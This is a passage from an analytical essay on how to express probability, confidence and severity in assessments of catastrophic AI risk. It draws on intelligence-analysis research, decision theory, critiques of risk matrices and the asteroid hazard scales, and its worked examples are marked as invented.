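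*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) sets out how the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, should present uncertainty. It divides readers into "entry", "informed" and "technical" levels and gives separate advice for each. It distinguishes eight ways of expressing uncertainty, including a verbal description of its size, a precise probability, an approximate probability, a full distribution and an "inconclusive assessment".

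A layered format for AI could use both ideas. The minister's summary might give one probability, the adviser's version might give its range and the reasons for it, and the regulator's file might contain the full distribution. Assessors who cannot reach a conclusion would have a recognised way of saying so, instead of choosing a vague word that readers take for a low probability.

EFSA's verbal scale suits AI risk less well. As Teigen reproduces it, its nine bands do not overlap, which avoids the confusion caused by the IPCC's overlapping bands, but the lowest band covers 0 to 1% and is labelled "almost impossible". That label would apply to the expert panel's estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people.

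The experiments support some more specific rules for a statement about catastrophic AI risk:

- Put the probability in the sentence. Readers often ignore a link, and even a table they have seen helps them much less.
- Give the range the assessors believe, not the standard band for the word. Mandel and Irwin warn that a reader of "likely [55%-80%]" may take the numbers as the analyst's own range for that event, when the analyst actually had 75–85% in mind.
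- State both ends of the range. Harris and colleagues found that people's answers drifted less towards 50% when they saw "0–33%" than when they saw "< 33%".
- Leave out the word when the probability is very small. People tend to read words such as "rare" as far too high, and a correct number beside the word may not undo this.
- Define the event exactly. Readers in the 2009 experiment gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about the "most extreme" hot nights than in one about a rise in sea level of 4 metres, perhaps because the first event was vaguer.
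- Avoid double negatives, and consider giving the chance that the event will not happen as well. Teigen suggests that communicators may need to alternate between the two descriptions to be balanced.

With an invented range added, the estimate for the biological attack might become:

> If developers keep their current safeguards, there is about a 2% (1 in 50) chance that an AI-assisted biological attack kills more than one million people before the end of 2031. Our range is 0.5% to 6%. The chance that no such attack happens is about 98%.

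The last rule has the weakest evidence, and a hurried minister might remember only the 98%. Hart and colleagues accept that parts of their guidance rest on judgement because research is limited. They ask for studies that involve decision-makers and test whether format affects decisions.

Such a study need not be large. Among Wintle and colleagues' volunteers, 59% gave a best estimate inside the official band when they saw only words, and 82% did when they saw numbers in brackets. If the difference were as large among officials, and each official read one sentence, a trial with about 58 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. A large government department could recruit that many from its own staff and ask them for a decision as well as a number.

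## Whether confidence can be kept apart from likelihood

The rewritten estimate for the biological attack gives ministers a probability of about 2% and a range of 0.5% to 6%, but it omits the confidence level that a layered format is supposed to include. Some decision theorists would consider that level unnecessary because they think a probability fully expresses how unsure someone is. On their view, an adviser with weak evidence should already have allowed for that when choosing the number. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, treat "5%, well supported" and "5%, a guess" as different messages. The two may call for different decisions, especially about whether to wait for more evidence.

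### Why a range implies a single number

In spring 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, the senior CIA official Michael Morell said 60%, and a few people gave estimates as low as 30 or 40%. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about even.

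*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues that anyone choosing between courses of action can reduce such a range to one number. Suppose a player wins a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two urns. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red, in the other 80%, and the player cannot tell them apart. The chance of winning is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%, so the player should bet as if there were one urn with 60% red marbles. An analyst who finds 40% and 80% equally plausible should likewise say 60%, and an adviser who finds 0.5% and 6% equally plausible for the biological attack should tell the minister 3.25%. The estimate of 2% makes sense only if the adviser thinks the lower figures are more plausible.

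Many people will pay more to bet on an urn with exactly 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture. They do so whichever colour wins, which implies they think red and black each have less than an even chance in the unknown urn, and that is impossible. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that the preference makes no rational sense. Its defenders could reply that these people dislike staking money on odds nobody knows, and have not misjudged the odds.

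### When the same 5% calls for different decisions

Friedman and Zeckhauser still want analysts to report confidence, because a single probability does not show whether waiting would be worthwhile. They recommend giving decision-makers one probability and an assessment of how much that probability might change if analysts collected more information.

In an invented example, releasing an AI model would bring benefits of $6 billion but carry a 5% chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected value of releasing it now is therefore $6 billion − $5 billion = $1 billion. The developer could instead spend six months on a study, at a cost of $0.5 billion, and then decide.

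| | "5%, a guess" | "5%, well supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after the study, each equally likely | 1% or 9% | 4.5% or 5.5% |
| Value of releasing now | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Decision after the study | Release at 1%, cancel at 9% | Release either way |
| Value of waiting, after the cost of the study | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Better choice | Wait | Release now |

If the 5% is a guess, the study has an even chance of preventing a release that would do more harm than good. The study would be a waste if the 5% is well supported, because it could not change the decision.

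Weak evidence for an estimate is a poor reason to delay a decision unless further study could improve the estimate. Evaluators could probably find out within months whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, but few experiments would greatly change an estimate of the chance that people eventually lose control of AI.

### Three meanings of confidence

In a later article, Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, divide confidence into three parts:

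- Reliability of available evidence is how far a judgement rests on knowledge of the particular case instead of the analyst's prior assumptions.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how widely informed people could differ about the right probability.
- Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate might change with further study, given the time and money available.

How likely an event is judged to be, how much evidence supports that judgment, how far experts agree on it, and how much it may change can vary independently. A doctor who calls a disease very unlikely because it is rare has little evidence about the patient, while one who says the same after many tests has a lot. Climate scientists may have detailed simulations and still disagree because their models differ. Any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative and open to dispute,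 but it may be unlikely to change much before a government has to act on it.

Responsiveness seems to have determined the timing of the Abbottabad raid. When officials first told Obama in autumn 2010 that bin Laden might be there, he asked them to look for other ways to collect information. By spring 2011 they had exhausted the practical options without identifying the occupants. Waiting would no longer improve the evidence, and each further week increased the risk that bin Laden would leave.

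Reliability matters more for whether a government can justify its actions than for calculating expected costs, where it makes no direct difference. In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme. But he gave the judgement only low confidence, because the agency could not find the programme's other parts. Bush's policy on pre-emptive attacks required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify restrictions on AI concerns the same kind of evidence.

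### How security professionals respond to confidence

To find out whether officials use these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 military officers and civilian security professionals at the US National War College, 88% of those they approached. Each respondent read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The scenarios included a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that hostages were inside a compound, and described whether analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment. The researchers assigned each of these details at random. Respondents rated on seven-point scales whether leaders should approve the action, whether they should gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic and whether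 it would be hard to defend in public.

The probability and each part of confidence affected at least two of the four answers. All had statistically significant effects on whether to approve the action except reliability, which narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). Responsiveness affected the wish to gather more information at least twice as much as it affected any other answer, as the theory predicts.

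Disagreement among analysts had a less expected effect. The table gives average support for delay.

| | Little disagreement | Substantial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Further study could change the estimate | 5.19 | 5.32 |
| Further study is unlikely to change the estimate | 4.31 | 5.01 |

When further study could help, respondents wanted to wait whether or not the analysts agreed. When further study could not help, disagreement among the analysts still raised support for delay by 0.70 points. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a sensible two-step rule, but by the reasoning in the release example it can be a mistake, because people would learn little from the delay. This mistake is likely with AI because experts disagree so widely.

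The experiment is good evidence that officials notice separate statements about evidence, disagreement and further study. It is weaker evidence that they keep confidence apart from likelihood, because nobody asked them what probability they had in mind when they answered. An officer who read "60%" and "little reliable evidence" may have answered with a lower probability in mind. The probabilities in the experiment were also far higher than in most estimates of AI catastrophe.

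In a second experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 online participants to forecast ten political events each, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. For each forecast, participants rated the three parts of confidence on five-point scales. They gave all three the same score only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the scores differed by at least three points. The differences were systematic, with people saying that they had unusually good evidence about Clinton's chances and were unlikely to change their minds, but also that reasonable people could easily disagree.

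A single entry such as "confidence: low" would hide all of this. For the biological attack, an adviser could replace it with something like this, using invented details:

> The evidence is expert judgement and a few laboratory trials. Informed estimates run from 0.5% to 6%. A larger trial, due in nine months, could move our estimate below 1% or above 4%.

Intelligence agencies have found the single label hard to use. The National Intelligence University paper describes likelihood and confidence as "separate but not separable", because the same factors, such as source quality, affect both. In 1984 an American committee issued a table that matched likelihood phrases to ranges of probability, but called it a "Confidence Level Table". Agencies were still revising their guidance in December 2018, nearly four years after a rule required them to put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences.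 The paper asks its readers whether to reinforce confidence levels, refine them, replace them or do nothing. It quotes one analyst who thought that agencies were trying to use one scale for "concepts that require at least two scales".

### When the argument may be wrong

For very small probabilities, doubts about the evidence can change the likelihood itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

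*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%. The argument is 90% likely to be sound, and the risk is 1% if it is not. The total is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the headline figure. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the argument were 99% likely to be sound, the total would be about 0.02%, still twice the headline.

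The result also depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest number to estimate.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Total if the risk is otherwise 0.1% | Total if it is otherwise 1% | Total if it is otherwise 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.019% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.011% | 0.020% | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 0.010% | 0.011% | 0.020% |

Low confidence in an argument pulls the risk estimate towards what the risk would be without that argument, which can lower the estimate as well as raise it. If an argument implied a 20% risk and had the same 90% chance of being sound, and the risk were otherwise 1%, the overall estimate would fall to 18.1%. When the argument implies a tiny risk, almost any estimate made without it would be higher, so low confidence is a reason to assign a higher likelihood.

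A company that raises a risk rating from "very low" to "low" because it has become less sure of its argument, as Anthropic may have done in August, could be correctly reporting a higher probability. If so, it should say that the probability has risen, because readers may otherwise dismiss the change as caution.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look for failures in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. The theory was at fault when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The model was at fault in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The calculations were at fault when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999, because one piece of software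 used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Retractions give a rough lower limit for how often published arguments contain serious errors. One statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Arguments about AI catastrophe probably fail more often, because they concern systems that nobody has built and no tested theory supports them. A 10% chance that such an argument has a serious flaw does not seem pessimistic.

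Physicists have faced the problem with particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis of a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. People could observe only a planet that had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. They corrected for it and got an even lower limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion a year. A failed argument for safety therefore does not necessarily mean that the danger is real.

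*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts asked to rule on dangerous experiments. It cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. A judge who hears such a number should probably pay more attention to the chance that someone has made a mistake.

Using several independent arguments reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and argued that any black hole would quickly decay. If that was wrong, other physics made it unlikely that a black hole could be both stable and electrically neutral. If that was wrong too, the long lives of dense stars showed that any stable black hole would grow too slowly to matter. Three independent arguments that each have a 10% chance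 of failing have a 0.1% chance of all failing. Arguments that an AI model is safe, such as Anthropic's arguments about misalignment, are rarely this independent.

Some readers worried that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that, if there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to end the world, holding it is just as likely to do so. They also apply the method to their own reasoning, which in their main example raises a report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If that reasoning had a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

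### Whether a low probability can have low confidence

The National Intelligence University considers it nonsensical to say that one invented country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and that the analysts have low confidence in this. Hayden told Bush something very similar about the Syrian reactor, and it made sense. He was sure because of what else he knew about Syria, but he had low confidence because he had little direct evidence of a weapons programme.

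A very low probability with low confidence can make sense for the same reason. The doctor who has run no tests can still call a rare disease very unlikely, because the base rate keeps the estimate low even if the doctor's other reasoning is wrong. An AI catastrophe has no such base rate, so an adviser who writes "0.01%, low confidence" has to explain what would keep the risk that low if the main argument failed.

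Anyone who doubts an argument should include that doubt in the probability, as decision theorists say. But a minister who reads "0.01%, low confidence" cannot tell whether the adviser has done so. The minister should raise the figure if the adviser left the doubt out, but otherwise raising it would count the same doubt twice. A short note such as "this estimate allows for the chance that our argument is wrong" would tell the minister that the doubt is already included.

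### Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

The decision theorists Hill, Bradley and Helgeson offer a formal way to keep confidence separate from likelihood. They represent a person's beliefs by nested sets of probabilities. A narrow set contains the values the person thinks most credible, and the wider sets around it are held with more confidence. Like Belief and Plausibility, the sets show how much is unknown. They also link it to the stakes, because a higher-stakes decision requires more confidence and therefore a wider set.

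In an invented example, a company's safety team has moderate confidence that the chance of a serious accident after a release is between 0.01% and 0.05%, and high confidence that it is between 0.001% and 1%. The board uses the narrower range for low-stakes decisions and the wider range for very high-stakes ones. It judges each release by the highest probability in the relevant range, which is one cautious way to apply the framework.

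| | Trial with vetted users | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of an accident | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Set the board uses | Narrow, up to 0.05% | Wide, up to 1% |
| Highest expected loss | $0.5 million | $10 billion |
| Decision | Go ahead | Do not release |

A board that used a single estimate of 0.03% would approve both, because the public release multiplies both the benefit and the loss by a thousand. With the nested sets, a board can accept a small gamble on moderate confidence and refuse the same gamble at a scale that could ruin a country, which many people would find reasonable. The approach also gives confidence levels like the IPCC's a practical use, since authors could attach medium confidence to a narrow range and high confidence to a wide one.

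One objection is that a company could divide the public release into a thousand small ones. The board would approve each under the narrow set, though together they would bring the same total benefit and expected loss as the release it refused. The board could count a planned series as one decision, but it would then need a rule for when decisions belong together. At the highest stakes, if the widest set always includes a probability of 1% or more, the board may never approve anything, however good the main evidence becomes. The approval rule also doesn't specify how much confidence a given level of stakes requires, so somebody has to make that political choice.

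### Strength of knowledge

Risk scientists have a simpler way to qualify a probability. In a method Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed in 2009, assessors rate the knowledge behind the probability as strong, moderate or weak. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes data, methods, assumptions and theory in this knowledge. The rating is mainly for people outside the assessment team, who may have to decide whether to collect more data or change a plan.

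Strength of knowledge differs from the quality of the assessment. A careful team with little data should rate its knowledge as weak, but its work may be better than that of a team with plenty of data and hidden assumptions. A rating of "weak" should therefore not embarrass an honest assessor. If boards at AI companies treat it as a sign of poor work, staff will learn to write "moderate" even when their knowledge is weak.

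Wilson and colleagues also describe interval probabilities, such as a 25 to 50% chance that a model gives inaccurate information. This means the error is judged at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than one head in one toss. They report some consensus that a probability is more informative and trustworthy with a strength-of-knowledge rating than with other kinds of uncertainty judgement. They support this with work that Aven co-wrote, so independent tests with decision-makers would be useful. AI researchers often omit even ordinary statistical uncertainty. In the evaluations of AI hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of results had no estimate of variability.

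A strength-of-knowledge rating is narrower than Friedman and Zeckhauser's scheme and mostly covers the reliability of the evidence. A minister cannot tell from a rating of "weak" whether the evidence will improve by next year, so it would still be useful to add a separate line on what further study could change.

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine one whose claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It is an inability argument, which tries to show that the system lacks the skills to do serious harm. Besides the claim about risk, a reader needs to know how likely the argument is to support it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts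 a sunny day and adds that such forecasts prove right 95% of the time.

Assessors first examine the logic of the argument and the weight of its evidence. Critics inside and outside the company then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. Assessors give each basic claim a probability of being true and combine these into a probability for the main claim. For some of these estimates, Barrett and colleagues use several language models as the experts in a Delphi exercise. Outsiders can repeat the exercise and read the reasoning more easily than they could with human experts, but the models may share the same mistakes.

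Combined confidence falls quickly as an argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. Adding up the doubts gives about the same answer (7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%). An argument with 50 components would need about 99.9% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach such levels, especially for claims about what people will do. Independent arguments for the same claim might help, as they did for the collider.

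Even 95% confidence in the argument may be far too low for a catastrophic risk. Suppose the main claim is that a release carries at most a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, and the chance is 1% if the argument fails. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.06%. To reduce that to 0.02%, the developer would need about 99% confidence in the whole argument and almost 99.9% in each of the seven components.

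A developer can be more confident in a weaker claim. "The system poses no cyber risk" is hard to support, whereas "the chance of more than a stated number of deaths is at most 1%" is easier. The weaker claim may be more useful to a board, provided its members notice that it allows up to a 1% chance of disaster.

Executives may have little technical training, and Barrett and colleagues recommend showing them confidence in pictures instead of text where possible. But a green light labelled "95% confident" would look reassuring and hide the calculation above. A diagram of the argument could instead mark its weakest component and show the estimated risk if that component failed. The directors could then ask how long it would take to test that component, and whether the release can wait.

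## What rating scales and risk matrices lose when harm is extreme

Boards and ministers are more likely to see a risk matrix than a diagram of an argument. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that organisations used matrices for everything from terrorism to highway projects, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions. He measured risk as expected harm (likelihood multiplied by severity) and worked out when the colours in a matrix ranked risks in the same order as their expected harm.

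### Cox's results

Suppose a risk matrix has three equal likelihood bands, covering 0 to 100%, and three equal severity bands, covering 0 to 100% of the worst harm on the scale.

| | Likelihood 0–33% | Likelihood 33–67% | Likelihood 67–100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 67–100% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Severity 33–67% | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Severity 0–33% | Green | Green | Green |

Cox sets three conditions for a consistent matrix, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers:

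- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell has a greater expected harm than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in likelihood and severity cannot take a risk straight from green to red without passing through yellow.
- Consistent colouring: cells that cover similar expected harms have the same colour, as far as the grid allows.

This grid meets all three. Its smallest red risk is a 67% chance of 67% of the worst harm, which is an expected harm of 44%. Its largest green risk is a 33% chance of the worst harm, which is an expected harm of 33%.

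Cox proved that a matrix can meet the conditions only if the lowest likelihood band and the lowest severity band are green throughout, with no red cells in the bands next to them. Colouring the cell for improbable catastrophes red would break the first condition, because the cell also includes catastrophes so unlikely that their expected harm is close to zero. Officials may still want it red so that nobody overlooks improbable catastrophes.

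Even a consistent matrix has poor resolution. It is guaranteed to rank two risks correctly only when one is red and the other green. If risks fall evenly across the grid above, about 12% of pairs (2 × 1/9 × 5/9) meet that condition. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs.

A risk matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. In the same grid, a 34% chance of 34% of the worst harm is yellow, while a 33% chance of the worst harm is green, although its expected harm is almost three times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

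Risk matrices perform worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms are less likely. Suppose a two-by-two grid splits both scales at 50% and rates a risk "low" if both values are in the lower half, "high" if both are in the upper half, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose also that each risk's likelihood and severity add up to 75%.

| Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
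|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 6.5% | Medium |
| 30% | 45% | 13.5% | Low |
| 40% | 35% | 14% | Low |
| 65% | 10% | 6.5% | Medium |

Every "medium" risk on this line is smaller than every "low" one, so an official who used the grid to rank a medium risk against a low one would always get the order wrong, while a coin toss would get it right half the time. Probability and severity are probably negatively correlated for AI risks too, since forecasters think an accident that kills dozens of people is much more likely than one that kills hundreds of millions.

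### When "catastrophic" has no upper limit

Wide bands can make a risk matrix rank a far smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix rates likelihood as "high" from 10% and severity as "catastrophic" from one million deaths. Risk A is a 12% chance of one million deaths, and risk B is a 5% chance of one billion. Both are rated catastrophic, but only A is rated high in likelihood, so A ranks above B even though B's expected death toll is more than 400 times as large.

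The matrix rates both risks as catastrophic, so it ranks them by likelihood alone and puts A above B. It would do so even if B killed everyone on Earth. But A's expected toll is 120,000 deaths and B's is 50 million, over 400 times as many. The two expected tolls would be equal if B killed only 2.4 million people.

The matrix loses information about extreme harm because its open-ended severity band stretches from one million deaths to about 8 billion, while its "high" likelihood band covers only a tenfold range. Forecasters of AI catastrophe cannot ignore this because they consider events ranging from a million deaths to extinction, although most safety engineers can, since no factory accident could kill a billion people.

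Many people who reject expected deaths as a measure of risk would give extra weight to disasters that threaten civilisation, which would put B even further ahead. The matrix has the right order only for someone who thinks a billion deaths are less than 2.4 times as bad as a million.

The bottom likelihood band causes a similar problem. If it covers everything below 1%, it has no useful lower limit, like the UK register's lowest band. The cell where this band meets the "catastrophic" one includes both a one-in-a-billion chance of a million deaths (0.001 expected deaths) and a 0.9% chance of killing 8 billion people (72 million expected deaths), so a minister would learn almost nothing about a risk from the cell's colour. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's 0.3% estimate for 2030 would go in the same cell.

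### Bands a factor of ten apart

Defenders of matrices can reply that these are faults of particular bands, and that bands a factor of ten apart would remove most of them. For example, likelihood level −1 could mean 10 to 100% and level −2 could mean 1 to 10%, while severity level 6 could mean 1 to 10 million deaths and level 9 could mean 1 to 10 billion. Adding the two levels then roughly multiplies likelihood by severity. Risk A scores 6 − 1 = 5, and risk B scores 9 − 2 = 7.

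A total of 5 means an expected toll between 10⁵ and 10⁷ deaths, because each band adds a factor of ten to the uncertainty. Risks whose totals differ by two or more are therefore always ranked correctly. If the totals differ by one, the risk with the lower total may have the higher expected toll, but by no more than a factor of ten. Readers may be able to cope with such scales. In the experiments in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, nonlinear labels helped people understand a matrix with nonlinear scales.

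*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale of roughly this kind. The paper adapts the step-by-step method from nuclear safety described earlier. Assessors consider what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and whom it could affect. They trace the steps from each of these to a possible harm, then choose a likelihood level and a severity level for a stated period, such as one or five years. A spreadsheet converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands to avoid false precision.

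The table shows part of the conversion. The columns give the number of deaths at which each severity level starts.

| Likelihood | 1 | 20 | 700 | 40,000 | 3.5 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–10% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1–1% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.01–0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

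Risk A, a 12% chance of a million deaths, now gets level 8, and Risk B, a 5% chance of a billion deaths, gets level 9, so the two are in the right order. The top severity band is also much narrower, because it starts at 500 million deaths and the size of the world's population limits it to a sixteenfold range. Small probabilities no longer share one band, so a 0.3% risk is three likelihood levels above a one-in-a-million risk.

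### What the new tables leave unrepaired

The 400-fold difference between A and B now appears as a single level. Level 9 is so broad that it includes both a 10% chance of 3.5 million deaths and the certainty of human extinction.

Large reversals also remain. A 20% chance of 1,000 deaths, or 200 expected deaths, gets level 7. A 0.05% chance of 100 million deaths gets level 6, although its expected toll of 50,000 is 250 times as large. This happens because moving up one severity band usually adds one to the risk level, much like a tenfold rise in likelihood, but multiplies the deaths by at least 20, and by more than 140 at the top. Wisakanto and colleagues set the bands by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55, 89 and 144) and rounding the results, to reflect how harm from AI might cascade through society.

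At very low likelihoods, the last column errs in the other direction. A 1-in-50-million chance of a billion deaths has an expected toll of 20, but it gets the same level, 6, as the risk with 50,000 expected deaths. Giving extra weight to the worst disasters is reasonable, and Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for global catastrophes the size of the harm matters more than a precise probability. But a minister who disagrees with that weighting cannot tell from the level alone that it was applied.

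The method also keeps only the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so that milder ones do not dilute the worst. This hides how risk accumulates across scenarios. Suppose a system has ten independent ways of causing 100,000 deaths, each with a 5% chance. Each gets level 7, so the group does too. But the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which would get level 8.

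The published tables contain slips that a regulator would have to correct before using them. No likelihood level covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. Severity level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work for a year or more, although level 4 starts at 12 million.

Better tables would still depend on the assessors' estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that people have difficulty telling low probabilities apart and that nobody can properly validate estimates of events that have never happened. Wide bands make the ratings less sensitive to errors in these estimates. If assessors cannot say whether the chance of a billion deaths is 0.05% or 5%, the rating is still either 8 or 9. This stability helps a regulator who needs a threshold for action. It is much less useful to a finance minister, because a hundredfold difference in risk could justify a very different budget.

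### Two scales for asteroids

Astronomers also have to describe disasters that are very unlikely but potentially enormous, and they use one scale for the public and another among themselves. The International Astronomical Union adopted the public one, the Torino scale, in 1999. It runs from 0 to 10 and, like a risk matrix, combines the chance of a collision with the energy it would release.

The description of each level on the Torino scale includes advice. According to NASA, level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction. The description says that new observations will most likely lower the level to 0, and that the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. The Planetary Society's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* reports that astronomers later revised the wording to stress that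 further tracking nearly always lowers the level to 0.

Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, found the Torino scale too coarse for specialists. It can put very different risks at the same level and separate nearly identical ones that fall on either side of a boundary. The level is the same whether the impact would come in 90 days or 90 years, which is why *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* recommended always reporting the level with the date. The scale gives less weight to very large impacts than a measure based on expected energy does, much as the matrix gave too little weight to risk B. Chesley and colleagues thought the scale's simplicity was still right for the public, and designed the Palermo scale for astronomers.

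The Palermo value is

*PS* = log₁₀ [ *P* / (*f* × *T*) ], where *f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−4/5).

- *P* is the probability that this asteroid hits the Earth on the date in question.
- *E* is the energy of the impact, in megatons of TNT.
- *f* is the background rate, the yearly frequency of impacts by any object with at least that much energy. It comes largely from craters on the Moon.
- *T* is the number of years until the possible impact, so *f* × *T* is roughly the chance that some object at least as powerful hits the Earth in the meantime.
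- The logarithm turns each tenfold increase in relative risk into one step on the scale.

The formula for *f* gives an impact of at least one megaton about every 33 years and one of at least 1,000 megatons about every 8,400 years. A Palermo value of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background, and −2 means it is 1% as threatening. According to *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, values between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring and values above 0 merit some concern.

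The scale is continuous, so it has no boundaries at which a tiny change in probability could reverse the ranking of two risks. If it used deaths instead of energy and both risks had the same date, risk B would score about 2 points above risk A. Astronomers can also add up the relative risks from several possible impacts, instead of keeping only the highest. In early 1998, the asteroid 1997 XF11 had at least eight possible impact routes. The worst had a value of −0.45, and the combined value was −0.34.

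### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. They announced about a 1% chance of it hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 (CBS News, *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032 go up*). It was about 55 metres wide and could have released about 500 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb (Live Science, *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*), or roughly 7.5 megatons. The background rate for impacts of at least that energy is about 0.6% a year.

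On 18 February 2025 the asteroid's chance of hitting Earth reached 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The background chance, that any object of that size or larger would hit Earth in the remaining 7.84 years, was about 4.7%. The Palermo value was therefore log₁₀ (3.1/4.7), or −0.18, which means that for a few hours this one asteroid's chance of impact was about two-thirds of the background chance.

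The table shows the estimate through February, using NASA figures from Sky at Night Magazine and, for the last row, the International Asteroid Warning Network's final notice. The Palermo values are calculated from the formula.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 2.3% | −0.31 |
| 17 February | 2.6% | −0.26 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | −0.18 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | −0.50 |
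| 20 February | 0.28% | −1.22 |
| 23 February | 0.005% | −2.97 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | −3.07 |

The asteroid's Torino level stayed at 3 while the chance of impact tripled and then halved. The level had fallen to 0 by the time the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notified the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025)).

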